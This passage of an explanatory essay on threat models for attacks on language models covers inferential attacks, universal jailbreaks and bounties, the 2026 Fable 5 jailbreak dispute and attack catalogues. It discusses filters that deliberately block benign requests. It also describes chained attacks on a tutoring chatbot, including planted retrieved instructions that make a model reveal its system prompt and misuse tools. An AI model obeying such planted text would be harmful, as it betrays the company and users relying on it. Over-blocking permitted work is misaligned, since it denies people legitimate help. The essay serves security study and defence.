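A model is secure in this sense if no input ever produces a score of 1. For the inferential adversary, success depends on how much the conversation changes what the adversary believes. If a question has one correct answer, and the adversary gives it a probability of p<sub>before</sub> at the start and p<sub>after</sub> at the end, the score is

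$$p_{\text{after}}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that the garden measures 5 metres by 8, and a 90% chance after a series of permitted hints. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98. If the hints had raised the probability only from 0.1% to 0.9%, the increase would also be ninefold, but the score would be about 0.02, because the student would still be almost certain to get the problem wrong.

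Each definition counts some cases as successful attacks that the other does not. Getting a model to repeat a dangerous passage is a success for a security adversary but not for an inferential one, who learns nothing from it. Conversely, the student who pieces together the solution from hints has learned what the company wanted to withhold, even though every message followed the rules. This is good teaching in the student's case, but it could be disastrous if someone pieced together dangerous biology the same way.

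Glukhov and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a model behind a safety filter, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that the filter classified as unsafe. With one attacking model, the inferential attack scored an average of 0.95 in biology, compared with 0.43 for a conventional jailbreak. In chemistry the scores were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter also flagged the inferential attack less often.

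A definition of attack based on forbidden outputs therefore misses some of what developers are trying to prevent. If the security goal is to keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it, someone who deliberately assembles that knowledge from permitted answers is attacking the system. This attack isn't a jailbreak, because there is no refusal to get past. Making models refuse more reliably would not stop it, and a provider who looks at one message at a time might mistake the attacker for a biology student.

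Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on expected leakage to the inferential adversary also limits how useful the model can be to someone who wants similar knowledge for a good purpose. One defence they analyse withholds some answers at random. If the worst possible question could leak 2 units and the limit is 0.5, the model may answer only a quarter of the time, and honest users then get a quarter of the benefit. Leakage can also add up over a conversation. To keep ten independent answers within the same total, the limit for each would have to be 0.05, so the model would answer one time in 40.

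Replacing the first definition with the second would be a mistake. Some outputs do harm without teaching the user anything, such as a threatening letter or a sexual image of a real person, and in those cases the forbidden output is the right thing to measure. The second definition also requires estimating what the adversary already knew, which a provider can seldom do for a stranger.

### What makes a jailbreak universal

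Developers have mostly stopped paying for jailbreaks in general. OpenAI (2026) excluded them from the public Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March, which rewards people for reporting ways to misuse its products. Its examples of results it would not reward were rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists Google's programme as accepting reports of training-data extraction and model theft but not jailbreaks.

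A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for many different requests. It is more dangerous than a jailbreak that works for only one, because someone planning an attack with a biological weapon would need answers to many questions. There is no agreed definition of "universal".

| Source | What counts as universal |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 bounty | Consistently bypasses safety measures across many topics |
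| Anthropic, current bounty | Reliably gets policy-violating answers whatever the request |
| OpenAI, 2026 biology bounty | One prompt gets answers to all five test questions in a new chat |
| FAR.AI, 2026 | Works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in one domain |

The first two definitions come from Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* and *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026) describes OpenAI's test, and the last definition comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. A technique with an 80% chance of working on each biology question would count as universal in that domain under FAR.AI's definition, but if the chances were independent, it would work on all five of OpenAI's questions only about one time in three.

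The bounties also require the model to give a useful answer, not just to stop refusing. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its top reward to $50,000. Testers in these programmes have permission to attack the model, but the companies choose the testers and the questions, and require confidentiality.

FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak with its automated toolkit. In July 2026 the cost for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the domains tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures are for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI warns that an expert could find many more jailbreaks.

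Human experts have done better against well-protected models. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The report also says that one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), the institute's Xander Davies wrote that the time needed had risen from about ten minutes to seven hours. In 2026, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*.

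Protection also varies by subject within a single model. Davies described one that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful subjects, because companies put most of their effort into a few dangers. This explains how a developer can report strong safeguards on the day of a release while users post screenshots of the model being offensive. According to the summary of Davies's talk, more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, so the improvement came from work on safeguards rather than from greater capability.

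Automated attacks may also be catching up. Zhu and colleagues ran the strongest known one against three protected Claude models, and the separate filter missed between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests. On ordinary science questions, the same attack lowered the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Neither test measured whether the answers to the harmful requests would have helped anyone, but together they suggest that the filter was the main obstacle.

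### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026 the difference between bypassing a safeguard and helping someone cause harm became a matter of government policy. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

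The government and Anthropic described the finding differently. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of refusing to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said other models could do the same things. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes her as saying the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

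Anthropic later tested this claim. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. This is good evidence that the finding gave attackers little they did not already have, although the company had an obvious interest in the result. The test doesn't show that the safeguards worked. According to Axios, Anthropic had told officials that the finding revealed no flaw in its safety systems, but by 30 June the company was calling it a method of bypassing them. Sacks and Anthropic could both be largely right, because his account was about a bypassed safeguard and the company's defence was about harm.

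The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. By then, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic also proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task they work for, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily people can find them. The Amazon finding would have scored near the bottom on the first criterion.

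A shared scale might not end such disputes, because someone other than the developer would still have to check the scores. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies contest the severity of reported jailbreaks and decide for themselves when to fix them.

### Good reasons to get past a refusal

Some refusals of harmless requests are deliberate rather than mistaken. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that it knows are probably benign, so that a slightly disguised harmful request is less likely to get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The filter that ended the June dispute blocks even more ordinary programming work.

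A programmer checking their own software for flaws before criminals find them may have a good reason to get past the company's filter. The request threatens nobody, and it could help fix a flaw that might put people at risk. Calling the programmer an attacker seems especially unfair when the company admits it expected to block people like them.

The reply is that the filter can't distinguish the software's owner from a thief who sends the same words. Once a technique for getting past the margin circulates, people with worse intentions can also try to extend it to more harmful requests. The programmer has other options, since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic gives selected organisations a version with fewer safeguards. This answer is reasonable for a large company with a security team. It's less satisfactory for someone who maintains a small program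 alone, because the older model may not be good enough and they have little chance of being selected for the version with fewer safeguards.

The programmer is deliberately violating the provider's rule, so the attempt counts as an attack if the security goal is to stop users from bypassing the filter. If the goal is to prevent cyberattacks, the attempt doesn't violate it. A provider that treats every bypass as malicious will punish some of the people its filter was meant to protect, and will hear less from them about where the filter fails.

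## Do these attacks fit one threat model?

These attacks do not fit one threat model. In each, an adversary tries to violate a security goal, but the adversary, the asset and the people who could be harmed differ. The table gives answers to the six questions from the opening section for a typical version of each attack on the tutoring chatbot. The company runs the chatbot, while the provider holds the weights and has trained the model on past lessons.

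| Attack | Asset | For whom | Against whom | Access and resources | What counts as success | Who authorises use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | The chatbot's normal behaviour | The company | A student | Chat window | The chatbot drops the lesson and writes unrelated text | The company |
| Training-data extraction | Private messages in old transcripts | The students who wrote them | A stranger with an account | Chat window, many queries | A real message comes out | The provider and the company, although the messages are the students' |
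| Membership inference | The fact that a transcript was in the training data | The student in the transcript | Someone who already has the transcript | Word probabilities, and usually a second model for comparison | Guesses that are reliably better than chance | The provider |
| Prompt extraction | The teaching method | The company | A rival firm | Chat window | The rival learns the method | The company |
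| Weight theft | The weights | The provider | A criminal, an employee or a state | The provider's servers | A working copy | The provider |
| Distillation | The model's skill at tutoring | The provider and the company | A rival firm | Thousands of answers, and a model to train on them | A rival tutor that is nearly as good | The provider and the company, through their terms |
| Jailbreaking | The exercise | The school and the student | The same student | Chat window | A full solution before the student has done the steps | The company |

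A defence against one of these attacks can be nearly useless against another. A limit of 30 questions a day would slow a rival who needs thousands of answers. It would do little to stop a student who needs one full solution, and nothing to stop an employee who copies the weights.

Planning for the strongest adversary would not cover all the others, because they can't be ranked on a single scale. A thief with the provider's weights can query the model without limit but still lacks the company's system prompt, which the weights need not contain. The prompt is part of every conversation a student has at the chat window, though the student can't see the weights.

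### When protecting one party harms another

The attacks in the table threaten the provider, the company that deploys the model, or the students whose words are in the training data. A jailbreak can also threaten the public, for example if the chatbot writes malware.

These parties' interests can conflict. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* advises services to restrict or obscure the word probabilities they return, which protects the provider by making it harder to recover a model's last layer through queries. But the restriction also makes it harder for a parent to check whether the provider trained on a child's lessons without permission, because most membership tests need those probabilities.

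Logs create a similar conflict. A company that keeps the full text of every lesson is more likely to notice a rival collecting answers, but it also has another store of private messages that an employee could copy.

### Means and aims

Some of the names for these attacks describe a means and others an aim. "Divergence" names a means, because it describes what happens to the model, whatever the person causing it wants. "Training-data extraction", "prompt extraction" and "weight theft" describe what the attacker wants to obtain, by any method. Distillation is a means of building a model. A jailbreak is usually a means too, though it may be the whole aim for someone who wants to show that the refusal can be bypassed. Membership inference is an aim for someone who wants to know whether a record was in the training data, and a means for someone who uses it to tell real text from invented text.

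One act can therefore have two names. The 2023 experiment on ChatGPT was both a divergence attack and an extraction of training data, so a tally of attacks by name could count it twice. The names are also useful to different people. A report of divergence shows an engineer how the model failed, and a report of extraction shows whether anyone's secrets came out, but neither shows both.

A name that describes only the attacker's aim can also leave out where the secret was stored. Natanzi and Tang point out that leaks from weights, retrieved documents and logs need different defences. If the tutoring chatbot shows one student another student's message, the model may have memorised the message, or the software may have fetched it from a database of past lessons. Reducing memorisation would help prevent only the first kind of leak, and the second would need stricter access to the database.

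### How attacks combine

Attackers can use several of these methods together, so Natanzi and Tang don't treat the names as mutually exclusive. In one of their examples, an attacker plants instructions in a document that a model will retrieve, and disguises them with unusual characters. The instructions make the model reveal its system prompt and use a tool that has more permissions than it needs.

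Suppose a rival firm wants to copy the tutoring chatbot. It signs up as a student and asks about the teaching method, which the chatbot has instructions not to discuss. The rival uses a jailbreak to get past the refusal and extract the prompt, which includes the rule against full solutions. It then uses another jailbreak to get around that rule, collects worked solutions to thousands of problems and trains a small model on them to distil the chatbot.

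Some of the replies also contain what look like messages from real students. Without the model's probabilities, the rival can't easily tell which messages the chatbot invented. If someone leaked the provider's weights, the rival could compute the probabilities and pick out the messages most likely to be real. It could also search for more messages without a query limit, and the provider would have no record of the search.

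The attacks don't all have the same victim. The company loses its teaching method, the company and the provider may both lose business, and the students lose their privacy. The company might notice some odd questions and a student who asks unusually many questions about algebra. It would not see the rival training a model, because that happens on the rival's own computers.

Each extra step gives the attack another chance to fail. If getting the prompt, getting the solutions and training the model each had an independent 80% chance of success, the rival would complete all three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). Blocking one step would stop the rival only if it had no other way to get the same result. A rival that couldn't get the prompt might still work out much of the teaching method by studying the chatbot's replies.

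### How three catalogues sort the same attacks

Security organisations publish catalogues that give attacks standard names, and three of the best known come from NIST, MITRE and OWASP. MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, and its catalogue of attacks on AI is called ATLAS. The table shows where prompt extraction and distillation belong in each catalogue.

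| Catalogue | Sorts by | Prompt extraction | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | The property that the attacker wants to violate | Privacy compromise | Closest to model extraction, under privacy compromise |
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's tactics, and the techniques that serve them | Extract LLM System Prompt | Extract AI Model, under Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Risk to an application | Hidden Context Exposure | Unbounded Consumption |

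NIST's taxonomy clearly shows what kind of loss an attack could cause. For example, Vassilev and colleagues list direct prompt injection under all four attacker aims because it can serve any of them. But the taxonomy doesn't show who suffers the loss. A company's teaching method and a student's account of a family illness both come under privacy. Distillation also fits awkwardly, because NIST defines model extraction as getting information about the model, and a distiller who collects ordinary answers may learn nothing about the weights.

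The taxonomy doesn't cover copying the weights files, because copying them doesn't exploit what Vassilev and colleagues call the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. Someone who used the taxonomy to list threats to a model's confidentiality would therefore miss the theft of the complete model.

**MITRE ATLAS.** ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional computer attacks. In both, a tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into a system or getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 release of *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that conventional security models remain essential but miss some routes that AI opens to attackers.

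This arrangement makes chains easier to see. According to the jailbreak entry, an attacker may want to evade a model's safeguards, gain permission to use its tools, or turn an agent into a channel for controlling other systems. ATLAS also has a brief entry on file theft that refers readers to ATT&CK for details. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends using the two catalogues together when planning a simulated attack. ATLAS supplies the steps specific to AI, and ATT&CK the others, such as using stolen passwords.

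ATLAS makes it harder to see whether anyone had permission. Its entries describe what an "adversary" does, so the distillation entry doesn't distinguish a lab with thousands of fake accounts from an honest customer who breaks the terms. ATLAS also lists membership inference under exfiltration, whether the person running the test is a prying employer or a novelist looking for their own book.

ATLAS also rates the evidence that each technique works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting. The higher ratings are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". Membership inference and prompt extraction are rated Feasible, while jailbreaking and distillation are rated Realized. The rating for prompt extraction seems low, given that researchers had extracted hidden instructions from Bing Chat, a working product, by 2023.

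*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for gaps in its coverage of harmful content, attacks that use several kinds of media, and systems of agents, and for relying on documented attacks instead of also covering possible future ones. MITRE has since added more about agents to ATLAS, including an entry for tricking them into wasting their owner's money.

OWASP's Top 10 is for people who build applications on language models. In August 2026 it replaced System Prompt Leakage with Hidden Context Exposure. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the new category also covers other material in the model's context that the user doesn't see, such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents. Its severity ranges from informational to critical. That range suits the tutoring chatbot, whose prompt might contain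 only style rules or might contain a database password.

OWASP puts distillation under Unbounded Consumption, together with floods of requests that crash a service or run up its bill. Grouping them is convenient for a developer, because limits on queries help against all of them. But someone who floods a chatbot may want it to stop working, while a distiller needs it to keep answering. The category also draws attention away from the model's provider, which may lose more from distillation than the company running the application. OWASP's references for the 2025 entry even include Alpaca, an academic model from Stanford.

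In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that sorting threats by type doesn't show which part of a system is vulnerable or when an attack will take effect. For example, a document that an agent finds during a web search could corrupt its long-term memory and affect an unrelated conversation weeks later. Chu instead sorted 116 research papers by seven layers of an agent system and four timescales. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. Chu sorted the papers alone, and the results measure what researchers have studied, not how often attacks happen.

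### Do the catalogues match real incidents?

For its 2026 list, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against records of real incidents. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

The vote and the incident records differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, meaning wrong or misleading answers that look credible, came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident records.

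Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few people were attempting prompt injection, and the records don't show which explanation is right. Vulnerability databases are also an imperfect record of attacks. EchoLeak has an entry in one, although Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. A lab that distils a model through ordinary accounts might never appear in one, because it has not exploited a software flaw.

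OWASP's comparison tests the order of the list more than its coverage. It left out 1,075 incidents because they lacked detail, so it doesn't show whether they would have fitted one of the ten categories. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) looked for gaps more directly, by searching the AI Incident Database, academic papers and machine-learning repositories for threats missing from ATLAS. It lists cases from the database and the papers, and labels several incidents as traditional attacks rather than adversarial ones. Such a list can show that a catalogue is incomplete, but not what share of real incidents the catalogue covers.

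An apparent gap may also be a difference in wording. In 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their list of attacks to NIST's and MITRE's and found no counterpart in either for "adversarial fine-tuning". But NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, under the name "fine-tuning circumvention", and the July 2026 release of MITRE's ATLAS includes the same method under jailbreaking.

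Unlike NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's list includes misinformation even when no attacker caused it. A school that planned only for the attacks in NIST's taxonomy could therefore overlook one of the most common failures in the incident records.
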